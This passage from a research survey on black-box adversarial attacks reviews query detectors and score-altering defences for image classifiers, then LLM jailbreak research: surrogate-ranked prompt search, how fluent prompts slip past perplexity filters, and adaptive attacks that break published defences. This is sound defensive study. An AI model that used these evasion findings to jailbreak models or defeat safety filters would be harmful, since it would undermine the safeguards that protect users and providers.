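Blacklight instead compares each query with those from all accounts, and it needs no trained encoder. It rounds the colour values into bins 50 wide, so red values of 120 and 124 both fall into the bin from 100 to 149. It then slides a window along the rounded image and computes a hash of the values at each position. The window is 20 values long for small images and 50 for ImageNet. A hash is a code that is always the same for identical inputs and completely different after almost any change. Blacklight keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's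 fingerprint and raises an alarm if too many match an earlier fingerprint.

A detector that compares hashes of image windows across queries works particularly well against the Square Attack, because each new query changes one square and leaves the hashes of windows elsewhere in the image the same. PIHA, a similar detector from 2023, blurs the image, keeps only its hue and describes local patterns in coarse blocks.

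### Query provenance analysis

Blacklight and PIHA compare a new query with one earlier query at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the structure of the whole series of queries. Many attacks send a cluster of queries around the current image, update the image, and send another cluster around the new one. If each query is linked to the earlier query it most resembles, an attack's queries form a large, regular tree, while ordinary queries form small, scattered groups.

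Their detector, QPA, works in four steps:

1. Extract PIHA's features and find the most similar earlier query. Link the two only if they are more alike than 90% of a sample of ordinary queries.
2. Add up the similarities along all the links in each connected group.
3. Use a standard statistical test to pick out groups whose totals are unusually high.
4. Pass groups of more than 15 queries to a small neural network trained to tell attack trees from ordinary ones.

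Li and colleagues ran six attacks without surrogates on four datasets and mixed the queries into ordinary traffic, so that attacks made up 1% of the total. These are the published averages, which for PIHA leave out the handwritten digits:

| Detector | Attack queries detected | Ordinary queries wrongly detected | Queries before first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
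| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5.0 |
| QPA | 96% | 0.04% | 20.2 |

Blacklight's false positive rate was 13% in one test on handwritten digits but never exceeded 0.14% on photographs. The detectors differ more in how consistently they detect attack queries. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected 98% of the Square Attack's queries but only 3% of the Boundary Attack's, while QPA detected 99% of both. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that Blacklight and PIHA prevented all of these attacks from succeeding, so a detector can be useful without catching most of the queries.

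How much a false-positive rate of 0.04% matters depends on how rare attacks are. If one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a million queries would include 100 from attackers, of which QPA would catch 96. It would also raise about 400 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would concern innocent users. That is tolerable if the defence only rejects the flagged query, but much less so if it bans the account.

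Ordinary users also sometimes send similar images. When Li and colleagues submitted frames from face videos as queries, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.7% of them as attacks, PIHA 23.7% and QPA 0.23%.

### Using the sequence of scores

The two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) deals with this problem differently, by examining how the model's scores change across queries. Frames from a fixed camera may look alike, but their scores should vary without a clear pattern. An attack's scores tend to drift because it chooses each query using earlier answers.

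In the first phase, the detector groups similar queries, using a version of Blacklight's windows with secret random rounding. In the second, it takes the class predicted for the first image in a group and follows that class's score through the later queries. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which asks whether values close together in a sequence are correlated:

Q = n(n + 2) · [ r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h) ].

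Here n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between scores k queries apart, for k up to a chosen limit h. The detector waits for at least 15 queries, then raises an alarm if independent scores would produce a Q that large with a probability below 2.5%. The provider can see the scores even if the service returns only labels, so the test also works against decision-based attacks.

The next table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind set off an alarm. Each sequence contained 50 ImageNet queries. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the best overall accuracy.

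| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but also most of its detections, while the second phase removed the false alarms without losing any detections. This result probably overstates performance somewhat, because the similarity threshold was set using the Square Attack and stills from the same camera feed. A video of an object slowly leaving the picture could also make scores drift steadily.

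In a separate test on mixed traffic, the detector caught nearly all attack queries. Its false-positive rate on ImageNet averaged 6% and was 9% in the worst case. The paper defines this rate as the share of detected queries that were harmless, so it is not comparable with QPA's 0.04%. Detection took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

Adaptive attackers, who adjust their queries to a known detector, have defeated several of these designs. In Li and colleagues' tests, they succeeded on 78% of images against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but only 4% against QPA.

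### Why detection and false alarms rise together

Hooda and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a simple model in which the feature extractor rounds each of an image's d colour values to the nearest point on a grid. Each ordinary image lies near its own grid point. The attacker probes around an image by adding normally distributed noise to every value. The detector raises an alarm only if the rounded probe exactly matches an earlier query.

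Let q be the probability that the noise moves one value by less than half a grid interval, and α the false-positive rate. Their proof implies that

detection rate ≤ α + (1 − α) · qᵈ.

The exponent makes the limit very sensitive to the size of the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 82% of probes if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.125 grid intervals. At 0.15 intervals, the limit is 8%, and accepting 10% false positives raises it only to 16%. The theorem as printed gives a weaker limit, which is practically 100% for an image of this size.

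Real detectors accept partial matches, so their performance falls less abruptly. A second theorem, for more general feature extractors, also shows that the limit rises with the false-positive rate and falls as probes widen. Experiments with Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images showed the same pattern.

Wider probes also make the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate, so following it raises the target's loss less. But this applies to attackers who estimate gradients by probing. A hybrid can take its direction from a surrogate, so the analysis does not show how well detectors would work against one.

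### Random noise and reversed scores

The other group of defences alters the scores that the model returns. A score-based search often relies on a tiny difference in margin between two nearly identical images, so a small change to the scores can reverse the comparison.

The simplest way to cause such errors is to add fresh random noise to every query before classifying it. The same image then gets different scores each time, which hides small improvements. The noise also makes networks misclassify some ordinary images. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) measured this on ImageNet images that three networks had classified correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, made the networks misclassify 1.4% to 2.6% of them. Doubling the noise raised this to between 2.5% and 4.3%.

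An attacker can reduce the noise's effect by averaging several answers for each image. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested this with the Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network defended by the weaker noise. Averaging ten answers per step, with the query limit raised from 1,000 to 10,000, increased the success rate from 57% to 83%. The noise therefore mainly increases the number of queries the attack needs.

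Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, was published in 2022 and alters the scores after the model has chosen a label. Its linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each one:

shown margin = 2τ · ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L,

where L is the true margin and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, the defence shows a true margin of 5 as 1, and a true margin of 4 as 2. The second image is closer to fooling the target, but it looks worse to the attacker. A second version uses a sine curve, so that the slope is reversed in only part of each interval.

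Neither version changes the label, so they lose almost no accuracy. But the pattern is fixed, and attacks that account for it do much better. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, adapting the Square Attack to the sine version raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, or DLD, to mislead an attacker who follows the scores in either direction. It also divides the margins into intervals, but it splits each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If r is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, the defence shows one of two values:

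bottom + hτ + (1 − h) · r, or

bottom + hτ − h · r.

An image with a lower true margin also looks better under the first rule but worse under the second. The attacker cannot see which rule produced a given score.

Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3. Suppose the current image has a true margin of 3.0, which the defence shows as 3.9. The next candidate has a true margin of 2.8 and falls under the second rule, so the attacker sees 0.96 and keeps it. A better candidate with a true margin of 2.0 then appears as 3.2, and the attacker rejects it. A worse candidate with a true margin of 5.5 appears as 0.15 and would replace the current image.

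The defence changes no labels, and the margin it shows differs from the true margin by at most τ. Fu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images against the standard Square Attack and three adaptive variants, with a limit of 2,500 queries. The table gives the accuracy under whichever variant lowered it most.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
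| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, linear | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DLD | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Reversing the direction of the search broke the linear version of AAA but barely affected DLD. The most damaging variant against DLD sometimes accepted images that seemed worse, which helped it escape false minima. The comparison covers only four versions of one attack, none of which uses a surrogate. DLD's inventors chose all four, so a search built specifically against DLD might do better.

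### Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion

Random Logit Scaling, or RLS, multiplies all of the model's raw scores by the same random number m before converting them into probabilities. For two classes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the new ratio is

(p₁/p₂)ᵐ.

If the top two classes have probabilities of 60% and 30%, their true ratio is 2. With m = 0.5 it becomes 1.4, and with m = 10 it becomes 1,024. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same, but the attacker can no longer tell whether a change in the ratio came from the image or from m.

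The defence makes confidence scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between a ResNet-18's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 4.5% when it ranged up to 1,000. This could matter in medicine, for example, where users may act only on confident predictions.

The narrower range lowered the Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 100% to 60%, and the wider range lowered it to 49%. Averaging helped the attacker less than it did against input noise. In the ten-answer test on CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate from 40% to 55% with the narrower range. Dashtbani and colleagues used six score-based attacks, none of which used surrogates.

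Averaging removes random errors but cannot remove a consistent bias. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, therefore alter the scores without any randomness. Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. Their Gradient Confusion Defense, or GCD, uses the model's own gradients to look for scores that minimise

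∇f · ∇f̃,

while limiting the total change in the probabilities. A low value means that the slope visible to the attacker points away from the real one. The calculation adds about 15% to the time per query but does not change the label.

The next table compares the defences on two tests with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The first uses the standard Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,000 queries. The second uses two adaptive versions on an ImageNet vision transformer, and the table gives the better result. The last column shows the average total change in the probabilities on ImageNet, which can be at most 2.

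| Defence | Standard attack, success | Adaptive attack, success | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | 0 |
| Input noise | 80.5% | – | 0.11 |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| RLS | 47.3% | 36.2% | 0.33 |
| GCD | 30.7% | 30.1% | 0.58 |

GCD did best in both tests but distorted the scores most. Its average change exceeded the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after solving the problem. On the vision transformer, AAA did better than GCD against the standard Square Attack and did worse only when the attack adapted.

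The explanation for GCD's success is also incomplete. During ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average angle between the visible and true gradients was about 25 to 28 degrees. A direction 27 degrees off still lowers the true margin. Javeri and colleagues' theorem implies that a random search with very small steps would misjudge at least 27/180, or 15%, of those steps. That error rate would slow an attack, but it seems too low to explain a fall in success from 99% to 31%. The Square Attack takes large steps, so errors further from the current image probably matter too. Javeri and colleagues tested four attacks, none of which used a surrogate.

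### Which half of a hybrid each defence stops

AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD are designed to leave the label unchanged, so an image that fools the undefended model still fools the defended one. These defences can only make such images harder to find for attacks that follow scores. They do not help against label-only attacks, as the papers on DLD and RLS acknowledge. Label-only attacks include the surrogate-free DPAttack and the hybrid Prior-OPT.

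| Defence | First transfer image | Score-based search | Label-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful detector | No earlier version to match | Detects similar queries | Detects similar queries |
| Input noise | May change a borderline label | Hides small improvements | Makes labels near the boundary less reliable |
| AAA, DLD, RLS, GCD | No effect | Misleads the search | No effect |

The entries for input noise outside the score-based column follow from how the defence works, not from tests of those attacks.

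The effect on a complete hybrid can be estimated by separating its two stages. If a share t of the images succeeds on the first query and the search then solves a share s of the others, the total success rate is

t + (1 − t) · s.

In the Hybrid Batch Attack's test on CIFAR-10, t, the share of images that transferred directly, was 63.6%. A defence that blocked every later query would reduce s, the search's success rate on the remaining images, to zero, but the attack would still succeed on 63.6% of images. If the defence let the search succeed on half of the remaining images, the total would be 82%. Both outcomes are inferences from an experiment that included neither kind of defence. By the same reasoning, blocking the search is more effective when few images transfer. In the study's targeted attacks on ImageNet, t was only 3.4%, so blocking the search would have stopped almost every attack.

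Hybrids also need so few queries that a detector has little time to act. GFCS needed a median of four queries on an undefended ResNet-50, and BASES averaged two to three on three ImageNet networks. QPA's classifier examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and the two-phase detector also waits for 15, so both would usually act after such an attack had finished. Li and colleagues reported a similar problem with two adapted query attacks, which succeeded on 18% and 20% of CIFAR-10 images despite QPA. They explain that the attacks needed fewer than ten queries on some images, which made them hard to detect.

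Blacklight can detect attacks sooner, often on the second query, but then raises more false alarms on similar images. Using a surrogate to guide an attack does not in itself make successive queries less similar, so Blacklight might still catch a hybrid attack that needs several queries. However, Li and colleagues tested it only on attacks without surrogates.

Altered scores should affect score-based hybrids in different ways. GFCS takes its directions from surrogates and uses the target's scores only to choose which steps to keep, so false scores would affect only that choice. BASES would adjust its surrogate weights using false comparisons, though its first image would be unaffected. LeBA might be affected most, because it trains its surrogate's gradient to match changes in the target's scores and would therefore learn the wrong gradient. Testing these attacks against DLD, RLS and GCD would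 show how large the differences are.

To defend against a hybrid attack, a provider needs both a model that resists transferred images and a defence against the query search. PubDef with random input noise combines the two, although its query test used the Square Attack, which has no surrogate. A provider could also add a stateful detector to PubDef or to an adversarially trained model without changing the model's predictions on accepted queries. Evaluations of such combinations should report first-query successes separately from later ones, because a single success rate would not show whether the transferred image or the search had succeeded.

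## Combined attacks on text classifiers and language models

Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. If they replace "dull" with "slow", for example, there are no intermediate inputs to try. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that attacks on text therefore cannot rely on the invisible perturbations that work on images.

Gradients are also less useful. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing those numbers would help the attack. But the changed numbers rarely correspond to a real token, and the nearest real one may have quite a different effect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

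A stealthy change to a text must preserve its meaning and fluency. Researchers usually report the share of words changed, a similarity score from another network, or perplexity, which measures how unusual the wording is. The share of words changed is easy to count but doesn't reliably show whether the meaning changed, since deleting "not" from a review changes one word and can reverse its opinion.

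### Finding the words that matter

Word-level attacks on text classifiers usually first find the words that most affect the classifier's decision, then replace them until the label changes. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tried to make the first step more efficient. Their attacks are score-based and use no surrogate model, so "hybrid" refers to combining two ways of selecting words.

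One of these, GreedySelect, deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier to see how far the correct label's probability falls. This ranks every word but takes 200 queries for a 200-word text. BinarySelect deletes each half of the text in turn, then splits the half that mattered more and repeats the test. It finds a single word in about 16 queries, but it can miss an important word in a half that mattered less overall.

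Hybrid Select combines them:

1. Divide the text into N parts, delete each part in turn and query the classifier.
2. Keep the part whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability most, and divide it again.
3. Once the part is shorter than 10% of the text, delete its words one at a time to find the most important one.

With N = 3, the search narrows a 200-word text to parts of about 67, 22 and then 7 words. This takes nine queries, and testing the last seven words takes seven more. Finding the first word therefore takes about as many queries as with BinarySelect, but the attacker can compare the last few words individually.

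A sentence-level version first splits the text at sentence boundaries. Dynamic Select instead chooses N based on the text's length, using the values that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts. Every version then tries synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, using one query per synonym.

The table shows results for DistilBERT, a compact text classifier, on film reviews from IMDB. PWWS and CLARE are older attacks that also select words greedily. The query counts include only successful attacks.

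| Attack | Success | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% |
| GreedySelect | 99% | 425 | 7% |
| Dynamic Select | 98% | 456 | 8% |
| Hybrid Select, N = 3 | 98% | 392 | 8% |
| Sentence-level hybrid, N = 3 | 98% | 362 | 9% |
| PWWS | 100% | 1,498 | 5% |
| CLARE | 100% | 29,460 | 1% |

The paper's headline saving of 25.82% compares the sentence-level hybrid with BinarySelect. Compared with GreedySelect, the stronger baseline, the hybrid reduced queries from 425 to 362, a saving of 15%. GreedySelect uses one query per word to select words, or about 215 for an average IMDB review, so roughly half of its queries go on trying synonyms, which limits the savings from better selection.

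The reduction in queries also depends on the classifier and the text. On IMDB reviews, the sentence-level hybrid reduced the average number of queries for a GPT-2 classifier from 593 to 443 and raised its success rate from 90% to 98%. For a Llama 3 classifier, it needed slightly more queries than GreedySelect (454 versus 430). It also did worse on short news items, where dividing by sentence helps less. On those items, the ordinary hybrid reduced the average for DistilBERT from 153 queries to 138.

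The attacks that used fewer queries made more visible changes. On IMDB, CLARE used 81 times as many queries as the sentence-level hybrid but changed only 1% of the words. On the news items, Hybrid Select changed 28% of the words and succeeded 72% of the time, while CLARE changed 8% and succeeded 97% of the time. Changing more than a quarter of the words in a news item could easily alter its meaning. Belde and colleagues measured similarity with a neural network and did not ask people whether the texts had kept their meaning.

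These attacks had no limit on how many words they could change, which also hides differences in how well they select words. Without a limit, GreedySelect and repeated division into three parts both succeeded on 98% to 99% of reviews. When Belde and colleagues allowed at most 15 changed words per review, GreedySelect succeeded 56% of the time, with an average of 250 queries, while repeated division succeeded 41% of the time, with 83 queries. A limit on changed words therefore makes the comparison more informative, as a perturbation budget does for images.

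### Ranking candidate prompts on a local model

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for such prompts by optimising strings of tokens on open models, then transferred them to commercial ones. The transfer rates were 46% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's Bard and only 2% on Anthropic's Claude, for which the open model Vicuna was a poor surrogate.

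Two studies from February 2024 added queries to the target. In both, a local model ranks a large pool of candidate prompts. The attacker sends only the best few to the target and uses the target's token probabilities to choose which candidate to develop further. The image attack QueryNet similarly ranks candidates on its surrogates before querying the target.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to make a language model produce one exact harmful sentence, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. Prompts optimised on one Vicuna model never achieved this on a smaller one. Using the larger model to rank candidate prompts before querying the smaller one raised the success rate to 38.8%. But the attack could make around 256,000 queries per sentence, while the best hybrid attacks on image models often need fewer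 than ten.

A local model can be useful for ranking even if it is a poor source of transfer attacks. To attack a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B, which was unsuitable for a pure transfer attack because it had no safety training. The combined attack still produced 86% of the sentences for at most 20 cents each. Much depended on the starting prompt, which produced 28% of the sentences without any search. With random starting prompts, only two of 20 attempts succeeded.

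The other study, *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), explicitly adapted the surrogate-guided image attacks. On Llama-2-7B, PAL succeeded on 48% of 50 harmful requests, compared with 26% for a random search without a local model. This difference of 11 requests is reasonable evidence that the local model helped. Fine-tuning the local model on the target's answers lowered the success rate to 42% on Llama-2-7B but raised it from 78% to 84% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each change amounts to three requests, so neither is much evidence about whether fine-tuning helps.

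Both studies attacked models from 2023, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but their lessons for defenders remain more useful. Hayase and colleagues conclude that a defence that only stops prompts from transferring will fail, because the attacker can use queries to correct them. Restricting access to token probabilities, as OpenAI did in March 2024, makes these attacks more expensive. However, Sitawarin and colleagues note in the PAL study that this makes the service less useful and does not stop attacks that need only the answer text. They also suggest stateful detection but are unsure whether it would work for language models.

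Other researchers use "hybrid" to mean a mixture of prompt styles. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combines optimised strings with readable prompts, because the strings require gradients and modern defences can flag them as unnatural.

### Perplexity as a measure of stealth

Optimised strings often look like gibberish, and perplexity is the usual way to detect this. For a text of n tokens,

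perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(t_j | t_1 … t_(j−1)) ),

where p is the probability that a reference language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent text scores low because each token is fairly predictable. A perplexity filter rejects prompts above a threshold.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used *OpenRT*, a framework for running many jailbreak methods under the same conditions, to test whether more fluent attacks work better. They attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and measured the prompts' fluency by their perplexity under a separate model, Qwen3-32B. Their table covers 11 of the methods.

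| Attack | Perplexity | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqAR | 4.2 | 25.0% |
| ICA | 5.2 | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack | 5.4 | 22.0% |
| DrAttack | 7.1 | 32.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11.9 | 0.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 14.4 | 11.0% |
| X-Teaming | 14.9 | 75.5% |
| Mousetrap | 17.0 | 97.5% |
| Crescendo | 22.5 | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 23.6 | 38.5% |
| FlipAttack | 412.2 | 13.5% |

Fluency and success were almost unrelated across the 11 methods, with a rank correlation of about 0.28, which is too weak to mean much for so few methods. SeqAR's prompts were the most fluent but succeeded only a quarter of the time, while Mousetrap's were less fluent and almost always worked. Success on one target is also a poor guide to success on others, since SeqAR's success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% on DeepSeek V3.2.

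A filter that relies on perplexity alone, with a threshold of 30, would typically block FlipAttack, which rarely worked on GPT-5.2 anyway, and let the other ten methods through. Blocking Mousetrap would require a threshold below 17, which could also reject many harmless prompts that contain unusual names, code or typing errors.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found the same weakness with jailbreak prompts already circulating in public. A perplexity filter never triggered in 3,000 test records. The filter was designed for optimised strings, nearly 90% of which had a perplexity above 1,000, while the public prompts were ordinary prose. It failed even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it.

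Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can also hide a short burst of gibberish. If 90 tokens of a prompt have a perplexity of 10 and another ten have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20. *LatentBreak* (2025) tests a filter that slides a ten-token window along the prompt and uses the highest value. This reduced the success of several attacks, including ones that add optimised strings, to nearly zero. LatentBreak's own attack, which replaces words while preserving their meaning, kept a substantial success rate. Providers therefore need other checks, such as a classifier for harmful content, to catch fluent attacks.

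### Several attacks on the same defended model

Language models have no widely accepted equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks for image classifiers. Researchers have therefore tested many defences against only a fixed list of old prompts or a weak automated attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing a suitable method for each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The earlier results showed that particular attacks had failed, which is weak evidence of robustness.

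Human testers were still the strongest attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants together succeeded every time. A test counted as a success for the group if any participant succeeded, so the group's result measures the weakness of the defences better than the skill of a typical attacker.

Averaging over many attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because weak attacks lower the average. In the OpenRT tests, the average success rate on GPT-5.2 was 23%, but the best single attack reached 99%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was 13% and the best attack reached 75%.

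Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) counts a harmful request as successful if any attempt works within a fixed query limit. It includes a baseline that repeats the request without an attack. On Vicuna, this baseline succeeded for 58% of requests with five queries and 98% with 80, because the model's answers vary at random. On GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 7% to 11%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the query limit and this baseline.

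Luo and Han then tested combinations of defences, such as a filter on the prompt and another on the answer. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations blocked many attacks with little loss of answer quality. In contrast, the attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past several filters at once, probably because they were tuned to each defence, whereas Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded on undefended models. The combinations should therefore stop many ready-made attacks, but they are likely to block fewer attacks than Luo and Han's results suggest when the attacker knows which defences are in place.
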